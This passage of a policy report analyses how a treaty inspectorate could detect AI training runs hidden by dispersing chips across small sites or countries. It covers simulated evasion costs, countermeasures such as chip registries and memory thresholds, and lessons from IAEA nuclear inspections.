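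Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) disputes this in a press release, saying it trained a 107-billion-weight model over 1 Gbps links in July 2025. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim.

### The gap to a frontier run

Training Covenant-72B took about half the compute at which MIRI's draft would ban training. This was about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, a two-hundredth of 10^26 and a thousandth of 5 × 10^26, the largest run considered here. Dispersed training has therefore almost reached the strictest proposed limit but is still far from the frontier.

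In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in dispersed training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, dispersed training would catch up in about five and a half years. The two 2026 internet runs in the table fell behind that pace. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest dispersed runs up to 2025, and Pluralis-8B is below it.

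Epoch AI doubts that dispersed training will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. It expects that slow connections can be overcome. It bases its benchmark for volunteer efforts on Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak, the project could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A government or rich sponsor could buy chips instead of recruiting volunteers, so its main obstacle would be the export controls and sales records that feed an accelerator ledger.

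### Rahman's simulation of larger runs

Nobody has published an independently confirmed dispersed training run above 10^24 FLOP, so the evidence for larger ones comes from a simulator built by Rahman, a researcher at MIRI. It predicts that sites below the sixteen-chip registration limit could together exceed all the compute thresholds in laws and treaty proposals, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53.

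The simulator starts with the raw number of operations and reduces it for each source of inefficiency:

equivalent compute = raw compute × exchange factor × compression factor × divergence factor

Discounting the sites' total compute for each loss gives the compute that a single cluster would need for the same progress. Infrequent exchanges between sites reduce the total by only 2–10%, and compressing the exchanged data reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging model copies that have drifted apart, and this divergence factor leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute. A further factor applies when the sites split one model among them.

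At 10^25 FLOP, a dispersed run would cost about three times as much as a centralized one. Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26, so ten times the compute would cost more than a hundred times as much.

The models would also be worse than is usual for their compute, because a small site can't hold a large model and has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model about as good as one from a well-planned central run of 2 × 10^25. This may overstate the loss when the model is only slightly too small, since developers often overtrain small models to make them cheaper to use. Even so, a sponsor could exceed a legal limit on operations without getting a model as capable as that much compute normally produces.

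Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated them by 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of copies. Covenant-72B later provided a useful check on the simulator, and its compression worked better than Rahman had assumed. But it had at most 20 sites, so it provides little evidence about the divergence of hundreds of copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust and the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. That seems fair for 10^24 FLOP, only twice what Covenant-72B used. At 10^26 FLOP, even the general finding depends on methods that nobody has tried at anything near that size.

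Some of the assumptions also favour the evader. The simulated sponsor has unlimited good training text, its sites always report on time, and it can keep the project going for 740 days. The last figure comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing. If a run takes too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips, methods and funding will finish first:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

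The growth rates, expressed as natural logarithms of yearly multiples, are now about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which gives a run length of four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow them to 0.06, 0.41 and 0.03, which gives about two years. A successful halt would therefore make slow, secret runs more attractive. A two-year run needs about a seventh as many chips as a 100-day run, but inspectors and informants have about seven times as long to discover it.

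### What dispersal does to the inspectors' evidence

The next table applies Rahman's threefold penalty to the number of H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP. It uses the earlier assumptions of 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.4 kW per chip.

| Length of run | In one building | Across many small sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | At least 8,700 chips, 12 MW |
| 740 days | 390 chips, 0.5 MW | About 1,200 chips, 1.7 MW |

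Rahman calculated the penalty for two-year runs. A 100-day run would need more sites at once, and the penalty grows with the number of sites, so 8,700 is a minimum.

Dispersal raises the total while making each part much smaller. A site with sixteen H100s draws about 22 kW and fits in a room, with cooling that any office building might have. The effect on the evidence is very uneven:

| Evidence | Effect of dispersal | Reason |
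|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nearly useless | No large building, substation or cooling yard |
| Feeder and customer meters | Much weaker | Each site uses as much as a small business |
| National electricity balance | Slightly stronger in one country, much weaker across several | The total load rises but may be divided |
| Orders for large transformers and chillers | Nearly useless | Small sites use common equipment |
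| Accelerator ledger | Stronger | The sponsor needs more chips |
| Informants | Stronger | More people install and repair equipment |

In the fictional Norvia, whose grid carries an average of 400 MW, the 12 MW run would add 3% to demand. Monthly accounts could reveal an unbilled load of that size if Norvia's losses were as low as those in the United States, but not if they were as high as Pakistan's. On a single feeder, the smallest detectable load was 0.23 MW, so about ten unbilled sites would have to share one feeder before inspectors noticed them.

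The fast power swings of a training cluster would also be harder to detect. Chips within a site still work in unison, but separate sites are not synchronized between exchanges, so their swings would mostly cancel out across the grid.

The ledger counts chips wherever they are. Norvia's ledger had an unexplained remainder of 76 H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, these could complete at most about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, and dispersing them could only lower that figure. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take them about ten years at one site, or about thirty if dispersed. Inspectors can therefore rule out a dispersed 10^25 FLOP run on the recorded chips, even though they could never search every room in the country.

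Smuggled chips could still be missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million chips to remain unaccounted for worldwide, enough for more than a hundred dispersed 10^25 FLOP training runs if all were H100s. The threefold penalty on dispersed training therefore helps only where the records are already good.

### A state with few chips, few specialists and thin networks

A dispersed training run would be harder for a low-capability state than for a rich one. At 10^25 FLOP, the state would have to import three times as many chips as for a single cluster. It would also have few trained people to equip, connect and repair the many sites. Foreign technicians could do the work, but their visits to small sites around the country would attract more attention than a team working inside one guarded building.

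Slow connections would raise the cost further. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $31 million when each site has 100 Mbps, $119 million at 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. National average speeds are a poor guide to what the sites would have, because a sponsor who can afford the chips can also afford a business connection in a capital city. Slow national networks therefore mainly limit where the sites can be, and inspectors could start with the towns that have fibre.

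Frequent power cuts would also slow training. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue when a site drops out, but the operator would still have to run for longer or buy more chips to make up for the lost computing.

If the government is protecting the project, it may have little reason to disperse it. A 4 MW cluster can already pass for an ordinary building, so dividing it into hundreds of sites would triple the number of chips needed and create many more witnesses while adding little secrecy. Dispersal would do more to hide a 40 MW cluster, which is large enough to leave traces in images and electricity data. But that cluster would be for a 10^26 run, where Rahman's cost penalty is by far the highest.

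Dispersal also helps a cheat because each site looks legal. Under MIRI's draft, an unregistered cluster of 2,900 chips is an obvious violation once someone finds it, but an unregistered room with sixteen chips is not. The draft does count chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so the dispersed run would still be forbidden. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an owner could deny the connection. Inspectors would then have to prove that the room was part of a larger cluster.

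### Sites in several states

A sponsor could also divide the sites among several low-capability states. If the entire 12 MW run were in Eritrea, it would equal almost a quarter of the country's average electricity demand, but a tenth of the run would equal only about 2%.

National ledgers would also be a weaker check if inspectors judged each one separately. Norvia's remainder of 76 H100-equivalents was too small to pursue under the standard of Baker and colleagues. Sixteen countries with the same remainder would each pass, but together they would be missing about 1,200 H100-equivalents, enough for the two-year dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP.

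Inspectors can add the remainders together to deal with this. The ledger's rule for re-exports already prevents double counting. The sum would exaggerate the danger, because many missing chips are broken, unsold or misrecorded, and there is no reason to think that one owner holds the rest. A large total would still be a reason to look for links between the missing chips, such as a shared reseller, freight company or source of payment.

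This requires the states to let inspectors combine their data, and the total would be incomplete if even one host were outside the agreement. Responsibility is also unclear. If twenty governments each host a few sites below the registration limit, perhaps without knowing what the chips are used for, none of them has failed to report a large cluster on its own territory. An agreement would need to say who must report a network that crosses borders. The obvious choice is the body that controls the chips, with every host required to help inspectors identify it.

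### Which countermeasures could work

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and do not come from trials.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
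| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

No measure rates high against governments, which matters most when the host state may be part of the scheme.

Training of this kind would be hard to identify from internet traffic, even though the sites have to communicate. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see how much data moves and where it goes, but not what it contains. The volume is also modest. A Covenant update of 2 GB every 21 minutes averages about 13 Mbps of uploads, which many ordinary businesses exceed. In a low-capability state, the government may also control the network operators, so inspectors would depend on the government they are investigating for their data. Rahman thinks the problem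 favours the evader, though further research might find a usable signal. Limiting everyone's connection speed would hurt the whole country, and a government could exempt its own sites.

Tracing money works better against private groups than against governments. A company in a market economy would struggle to hide the $441 million that Rahman estimates it would cost to do a dispersed training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024. Auditors could look for large sums split into small payments, as banks do to detect money laundering. A ministry can hide the same spending in a defence budget, so inspectors would have to look for the money abroad, in the accounts of the sellers and shippers.

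Informants are more promising against a dispersed run than against a single cluster, because more sites mean that more people know about the run. MIRI argues that no organiser could be sure that everyone who installs and maintains the equipment would stay silent. This is probably right for a company, but Rahman's low rating of informants against governments is more realistic for the states considered here, where an informant may have no safe way to reach a foreign inspector and may not know what the chips are for.

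The memory threshold is the most specific proposal. In standard DiLoCo, every site has to hold a full copy of the model, along with the gradient and other working data for each weight. This takes about 14 bytes a weight in Rahman's model, so memory limits the size of model that a site can train:

largest model = 1,280 GB ÷ 14 bytes ≈ 91 billion weights

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total. MIRI's original draft limited only computing speed, but chips with the same speed can have different amounts of memory. A site could stay within the speed limit with more than three times the memory of sixteen H100s, and train a model of about 240 billion weights. MIRI has therefore changed its definition of a cluster that must register to include any set of chips with more than sixteen H100s' worth of either speed or memory.

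A sponsor who stayed below both limits would have to train a smaller, less capable model or split a larger one among several sites. The sites would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which slows training. Rahman estimates that the change would require about five times as many sites for the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly half. MIRI's earlier summary of the same research says the cost nearly doubles. The extra sites matter more than the extra cost because each one needs premises, equipment and people.

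The threshold would not stop dispersed training, and it would require some innocent owners to register. Rahman describes the burden as small because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, but newer servers have more. A university with two eight-chip servers of H200s, a later version of the H100 with the same speed and 141 GB of memory per chip, would be at the speed limit but well above the memory limit. A single server with eight B200s exceeds both limits. Registration is a small burden for such owners, but inspectors would have more small sites to check as newer servers replace older ones.

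A chip registry remains the strongest measure, because dispersed training requires extra chips and so leaves more evidence. If chips also reported their location, inspectors could see where small groups were, and it would be suspicious if a large number stopped reporting. Rahman also describes chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, and chips that can communicate at high speed only with an approved group. Rahman expects the second design to block dispersed training, but this is doubtful because DiLoCo is meant to work without high-speed links. To block it, the design would have to restrict slow connections too.

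Most chips already in use lack these features, and owners cannot add them to many chip models. Douillard and colleagues also showed that one training run can combine chips of different generations, so a sponsor could add old, unregistered chips to newer ones. For years after an agreement took effect, a registry would therefore be only as reliable as its initial inventory of existing chips.

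## Checking a suspicion on the ground, and the nuclear inspectors' record

The remote searches would leave inspectors in the fictional Norvia with eight servers' worth of H100s that nobody can locate and 15 buildings that might hold a cluster. To settle these suspicions, they would need explanations, documents and access, most of which the suspected government controls. No AI inspectorate has done this work, so the evidence comes from proposals and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has spent decades deciding whether states were hiding nuclear activities.

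### From a letter to a visit

Baker and colleagues list responses to an ambiguous finding, from mildest to most severe. Inspectors first ask for clarification, then concentrate their effort on the suspect site, then use methods more intrusive than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, they can demand that the state switch off its clusters until the inquiry ends. This demand would achieve little in a state that has declared no clusters, because the inspectors would not know which machines should be switched off.

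In Norvia, the inquiry might run like this:

1. Inspectors write to the government, naming the 15 buildings and the missing serial numbers, and ask for an explanation of each.
2. They request hourly meter readings, customer lists, purchase invoices and floor plans.
3. They interview the people who run the sites and the dealers who imported the servers.
4. They visit every site that remains unexplained.

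Visits are the most expensive and intrusive check, so inspectors should first clear as many sites as they can from records. Hourly readings would probably clear the five factories and cold stores but not the six data centers and four crypto mines. Those ten would need visits because customer lists are easy to fake.

But a letter asking about a site also warns its owner. The 37 servers of a 290-chip cluster weigh less than five tonnes, so one lorry could take them away overnight. A cluster of 29,000 H100s fills about 3,600 servers weighing 470 tonnes. At half an hour a server, ten crews working day and night would need more than a week to remove them, and they would leave behind a hall full of heavy cables and cooling pipes. Inspectors can therefore write first about a large site, but they should visit a small one before asking anything. Under a similar IAEA rule, a state normally gets a chance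 to explain an inconsistency before inspectors request access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

A government can also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation, or presuming that the state has something to hide, as nuclear inspectors may. This gives inspectors something to report but does not get them access. The IAEA (2026) reports that Iran told it in November 2025 that an agreement reached in Cairo on resuming inspections was no longer valid. In June 2026, the EU (2026) complained that the agency still could not verify Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium.

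Even a correct finding may not satisfy the accuser. In 2002 the United States claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. IAEA inspectors examined the tubes, read the purchase files and interviewed staff. In March 2003 they reported that Iraq had probably wanted the tubes for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded that month. They later searched Iraq themselves and found that it had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

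How many visits are enough is also a political question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Norvia's ten visits would run into a second year under the American quota and a fourth under the Soviet quota. A 100-day training run would be over long before then, so an AI agreement would do better to limit the time each visit takes than the number of visits.

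### Telling a cluster from a crypto mine in one visit

MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research says that, with current technology, inspectors could almost immediately count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. Neither MIRI nor Baker and colleagues explain how to recognise an undeclared cluster in a building supposedly used for something else, but a cluster's equipment differs enough from that of other facilities to suggest a method. The figures below are typical of recent equipment.

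| | AI cluster | Bitcoin mine | Ordinary data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Servers with eight accelerators, or whole liquid-cooled racks | Identical boxes about 40 cm long, with large fans | Many kinds of server and disk unit |
| Power | 20–130 kW a rack | About 3.5 kW a box | 5–15 kW a rack |
| Network | Often one 400 Gbps link per accelerator | One ordinary cable per box | One or two links per server |
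| Storage | Large and fast | Almost none | Large |
| Quickest check | Serial numbers on the accelerators | An hour of supervised mining | Power use of each rack |

A cryptocurrency mine is the easiest to check because its output is hard to fake. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can verify the results of mining quickly and with near-certainty. Inspectors could ask the owner to direct every machine to an account the inspectors choose, then compare the rate of guesses with the electricity used. Recent machines use about 15 to 20 joules per trillion guesses, so a 4 MW mine should make 200,000 to 270,000 trillion guesses a second. If a quarter of the power went to AI accelerators, the rate would be a quarter too low. Inspectors would first have to note the model of each machine, because older ones use about twice as much electricity for the same work. Some other currencies are suited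 to mining on graphics cards, and inspectors would have to identify and count the cards in those mines.

An ordinary data center takes longer to check because the forbidden servers may be a small part of it. If Norvia's telephone company had 2,000 servers in one building and 37 of them held H100s, inspectors who opened servers at random would need to open about 155 for a 95% chance of finding an H100 server. But an eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kW under load and an ordinary one perhaps 0.4 kW, so the 37 would use almost a third of the power drawn by all the servers. Inspectors could start with the racks that draw the most power and would probably find an AI server within the first few.

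The owner could switch the servers off for the visit, so inspectors should bring the feeder's meter readings from the previous weeks and ask about any sudden drop. They should also add up the load of every rack they have seen and compare the total with the building's meter reading. A large difference suggests there is equipment they have not seen.

For these checks, inspectors need the right to enter every room, measure power and open any server they pick. Software can list the accelerators in a machine in seconds, but the owner controls that software, so inspectors should also read the serial numbers on a sample of the hardware. They do not need to read anybody's data. In nuclear inspections, the host's representatives accompany the inspectors at all times, and a bank or ministry could reasonably insist on the same.

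Inspectors who visit a building can establish that it holds accelerators, but not what the chips have computed. The hardware would not show whether a cluster had trained a new model or only run a finished one. Inspectors would not need to know this under a rule that requires a state to register the cluster itself, because an unregistered cluster above the limit would break the rule however it had been used.

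### Informants and interviews

People may know about a cluster that satellites and meters have not detected. Baker and colleagues count informant programmes and interviews among the few methods that are ready to use, since neither requires new technology. They are less sure how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff, who might also notice a hidden cluster.

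A small state's project could involve far fewer. The next table gives illustrative guesses, not based on any survey, for a 290-chip cluster in an existing building and a 29,000-chip cluster on a new site.

| People with some knowledge of the site | 290 H100s | 29,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and managers | 5 | 20 |
| Buyers, shippers and accountants | 5 | 30 |
| Builders and electricians | 10 | 500 |
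| Technicians and guards | 10 | 100 |
| AI researchers and engineers | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 700 |

If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the site, inspectors would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of hearing about the small site and would almost certainly hear about the large one. The true chances are probably lower. One security service would vet and watch everybody, so their decisions would not be independent, and an electrician who is told he is wiring a telephone exchange may never learn what the building contains. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over much of the engineering, which would shrink the group further.

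Few citizens of a low-capability state can build or run a cluster, so some of the staff would be foreigners who eventually leave. Inspectors could interview them in their home countries, out of reach of the host's police.

Inside the country, the main difficulty is letting an informant speak without the government finding out. Baker and colleagues propose that the state send relevant employees, one after another, to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit lasts the same time, so nobody outside can tell who said more. They reject encrypted messages for people who may be under video surveillance or whose computers the state may have tampered with. They consider the visits impractical for all 100,000 employees of a company like TSMC, but Norvia's ten remaining sites might employ a few hundred people in total, and inspectors could see every one.

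The government could send actors or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors can test whether a supposed technician knows the job, compare the staff list with social media and published work, and check whether the headcount is normal for a site of that size. They can also show each employee what the state has declared about their workplace and ask whether it is accurate, since someone who knows of no violation may still spot a false statement.

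Rewards would encourage some people to come forward. The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the resulting fines, and Baker and colleagues put its awards in 2023 at $600 million. Rewards also attract false claims, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only after inspectors have independently confirmed what the informant said. Someone who informs on a government may value asylum more than money, but inspectors can offer it only if a member state agrees to take the person in.

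A witness's silence is weak evidence for or against a hidden program. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without an official or a tape recorder present, which made them seem to be hiding weapons that did not exist.

### What the nuclear inspectors can conclude

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and check the state's records. The agency can then conclude that the declared material has stayed in peaceful use. If a state declares no material, that conclusion covers almost nothing. To find that the state has no undeclared material, inspectors have to look in places it has not mentioned.

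Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rarely inspected undeclared sites. It visited declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear complex, about twice a year, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings nearby. The agency could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it has used that power only in Romania in 1992, with the government's consent, and in North Korea in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

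The discovery of Iraq's programme after the Gulf War led governments to agree the Additional Protocol in 1997, a second agreement that each state can choose to sign. It added three things:

- The state declares more, including nuclear research, uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, trade in listed equipment and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working.
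- They can wipe surfaces at places the state has not declared and test the dust for traces of nuclear material.

With both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. Its analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and use visits to resolve any inconsistencies. They repeat the evaluation every year, and a state can lose the conclusion, as Ukraine has because the war keeps inspectors away from some of its material.

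The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts decide where to look. They list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take, using a model of a secret plant and the equipment, industry and knowledge it would need. They class the routes as taking up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and put the most effort into the shortest routes and the most sensitive material. They also set a target for detecting each secret step on a route through visits or desk research. An AI inspectorate could do much the same using models of secret clusters of 0.4, 4 and 40 MW. But sorting routes by time would save it less work, because a state that already had the chips could finish a 100-day training run well within two years.

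The agency is slow to reach the broader conclusion. According to the EU, it had reached it for 75 states in its report on 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force. Nearly thirty years after the protocol, just over half of the states that accept the fullest inspections have a positive finding that they are hiding nothing.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that inspectors repeatedly failed to detect secret sites under the older agreements alone, but had no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. The record under the Protocol rests on at most a few known attempts at deception, and a successful one would not appear in it.

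### How long hidden sites stayed hidden

Four cases show what discovery has involved. The dates below come from official statements and IAEA reports, and the start dates for work are approximate.

| Site | Work began | Discovered | Time hidden | How, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment programme | 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | A defector's account and UN inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War |
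| Natanz, Iran (enrichment plant) | 2000 | August 2002, in public | 2 years | An Iranian exile group named the site; foreign intelligence services may have known earlier |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment plant in a mountain) | 2006–07 | September 2009, in public | 2–3 years | American, British and French intelligence; Iran told the IAEA days before they announced it |
| Al-Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | Spring 2007, by intelligence services | 6 years | Israel obtained photographs taken inside |

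Routine inspection found none of these secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes tips from national intelligence agencies as a normal part of the search for such sites. Scher and colleagues would rely on the same arrangement for AI. They think a treaty body does not need its own spies, because governments that fear superintelligence will watch one another anyway. This assumes that governments will watch poor countries as closely as rivals and share what they learn in time. Intelligence services had followed Fordow for some time before they made it public. Tips can also be wrong, as the case of the aluminium tubes shows.

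The Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar is the most useful case for anyone planning to rely on satellites. American officials said in 2008 that their analysts had spotted the building in images some time before they understood its purpose. Syria had hidden the reactor's shape under a plain roof and walls, and analysts needed photographs from inside to identify it.

The rest of the case took nineteen years. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency's board ruled that Syria had broken its obligations, but the Assad government never allowed a proper investigation. That government fell in December 2024, and its successors let inspectors back in.

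In September 2026 the EU (2026) welcomed the agency's confirmation of an undeclared Syrian reactor, a plant that made its fuel and a store for that fuel. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The new government had also led inspectors to an undeclared site. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports a find of about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The agency received the letter disclosing the site on 17 July 2026, according to *UAEA*, a report on the Turkish news site Haberler.

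Even after one of the most closely studied discoveries in the field, inspectors had not accounted for tons of uranium until a new government showed them where it was. The UK government's *Syria* (2026) notes that inspectors still have to establish where the uranium came from.

### The Small Quantities Protocol

The IAEA has tried giving lighter duties to states with little to inspect. In 1974 it introduced the Small Quantities Protocol, which was added to the safeguards agreements of states that had no nuclear plant and less than a set amount of material, for example ten tonnes of natural uranium. The protocol suspended most of the agreement's detailed rules while the state stayed below those limits. It spared poor countries paperwork and let the agency spend its time elsewhere.

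The agency could not check whether a state qualified. Under the original text, the state did not have to report what material it held and inspectors had no right to visit, so the only evidence that it held very little was its own claim.

IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System* reports that 76 states had such protocols in force when the board acted in 2005. In June of that year the board agreed that the protocol was a weakness. The Arms Control Association says that it considered two remedies and chose to rewrite the text. The changes, which IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out, translate readily to AI:

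| Original protocol | Revised protocol | Possible rule for a state that declares no AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No initial report | The state reports its nuclear material at the start | It lists its accelerators and data centers, however few |
| Open to a state that is planning a nuclear plant | Closed to a state with a plant or a decision to build one | Lighter duties end when it decides to build or license a large data center |
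| Notice six months before material reaches a new plant | Design details as soon as the state decides to build | It reports the owner, power supply and purpose before construction |
| No inspections | Inspections allowed | Inspectors may visit any data center |

The revised protocol still places a light burden on states. A state can combine its material reports into one annual document, and most of the detailed procedures stay suspended. The board restored the minimum that inspectors need to test the state's claim. A low-capability state could accept similar terms for AI with little difficulty, since it would have few chips to list and few buildings to show.

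Revising the protocol's text was quicker than updating the agreements, because each state had to accept the new version in an exchange of letters. In June 2025, almost twenty years after the revision, the IAEA counted 86 states with the revised protocol and 13 with the original. Saudi Arabia, which was building a research reactor, kept the original until the end of 2024.

The IAEA eventually stopped giving these states the benefit of the doubt. For 2024 it drew a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all had the original protocol. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (June 2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, confirmed that the agency still could not draw a conclusion for the states that remained. None of them has been accused of hiding anything, but the agency has no basis for ruling it out.

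An AI agreement could avoid this by including the reporting and visiting duties from the start, and by letting members change the rules for everyone by vote. The voting rule would be hard to negotiate, because governments dislike being bound by changes they opposed. But the sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's draft may need lowering as training methods improve, and an inspectorate could not wait twenty years for every state to reply to a proposed change.

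### A power that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for challenge inspections, which are designed for suspicions like Norvia's. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the other state may not refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

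No member appears to have demanded such an inspection. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish or malicious, and may face a demand in return. It may also have to reveal the source of its suspicion. Members have preferred to ask questions privately, and a first demand would look more hostile the longer they go without making one.

Scher and colleagues make challenge inspections central to their draft treaty, arguing that without a credible threat of detection, each party would expect its rivals to cheat. The chemical weapons record suggests that a right to demand inspections may not create that threat by itself. The IAEA's short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol have worked better, probably because they are regular and don't amount to an accusation. An AI inspectorate could copy this by visiting a few randomly chosen data centers in every state each year,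 so that a visit to a suspect building would attract less notice.

The chemical treaty's timetable would also be too slow for a small cluster. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the boundary, or five days in all. The state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, but the lorry with 37 servers could have gone by then. Five days would probably be short enough to catch the 29,000-chip cluster.

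### How well the nuclear record fits AI

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium particles, which survive cleaning and even demolition, as al-Kibar showed. AI accelerators leave no comparable trace. Once the servers are gone, the room that held them looks like any other room with a strong power supply. The best substitutes for physical traces are records that the owner cannot easily reach, such as a foreign supplier's serial numbers or meter readings that inspectors collected before the visit.

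Commercial trade makes accelerators harder to monitor than centrifuge parts in one way and easier in another. An order for centrifuge parts is suspicious in itself because the equipment on the nuclear lists has few ordinary buyers, whereas universities, banks and film studios buy accelerators. But a low-capability state has to import every accelerator, while Iran and Iraq could manufacture centrifuge parts at home.

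Large AI clusters are easier to detect by their electricity use than centrifuge plants are. A centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year needs well under a megawatt, while the cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run would draw 40 MW. This advantage disappears at 10^24 FLOP, where the cluster would draw 0.4 MW, in the same range as the centrifuge plant. But even high power use does not guarantee discovery. Iraq chose an enrichment method that used a very large amount of electricity, and David Kay, who led some of the inspections there, later described how Iraq had powered one plant through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away.

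Time is the most serious difference. The shortest interval in the table of hidden sites is about two years, seven times as long as a 100-day training run. Nuclear inspectors could tolerate such delays because secret programmes were slow. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that every weapons programme the older system missed came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. A sponsor would also need a year or more to build a new 40 MW site and collect the chips, which gives inspectors some of the same margin. But someone who puts 37 servers into an existing building might be able to start training within a few weeks.

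Late discovery of a training cluster is also worth less than late discovery of a reactor. Bombing al-Kibar ended Syria's chance of making plutonium there. But a finished model is a set of files that the owner can copy to another country before inspectors reach the building, so seizing the chips would prevent the next training run but leave the owner with the model. Daley therefore argues that a system that detects a run only after the owner has copied the model provides information but not a warning.

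## How confident the combined evidence can make inspectors

If inspectors check a country's import records, satellite images and electricity data and find no sign of a hidden cluster, the result should reassure them only to the extent that the search would have found a cluster if there had been one. Satellite images that show no large new building are strong evidence against a 200 MW site in open desert, but almost no evidence against 37 servers in an office basement, because the images would look the same with or without the servers.

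Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts a number on this. The chance that a cluster exists after an empty search equals the chance that a cluster exists and the search missed it, divided by the chance of an empty search for any reason. If C means that a cluster exists and N means that the search found nothing:

P(C | N) = P(N | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(N | C) × P(C) + P(N | not C) × P(not C)]

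P(C) is the prior, the probability inspectors assign to a cluster existing before they search. P(N | C) is the miss rate, the chance that the search overlooks a real cluster. P(N | not C) is the chance that a search of a state with no cluster raises no false alarm, and the first calculations set it to 1 for simplicity.

### One large cluster

The inputs in this example are invented. Inspectors start with a 1% prior that a state is hiding a 200 MW cluster. If it is, the accelerator ledger would miss the cluster 30% of the time, satellite images 10% and grid data 20%. If the methods fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss is:

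0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006

Bayes' rule then gives the remaining probability of a cluster:

(0.006 × 0.01) ÷ (0.006 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006%

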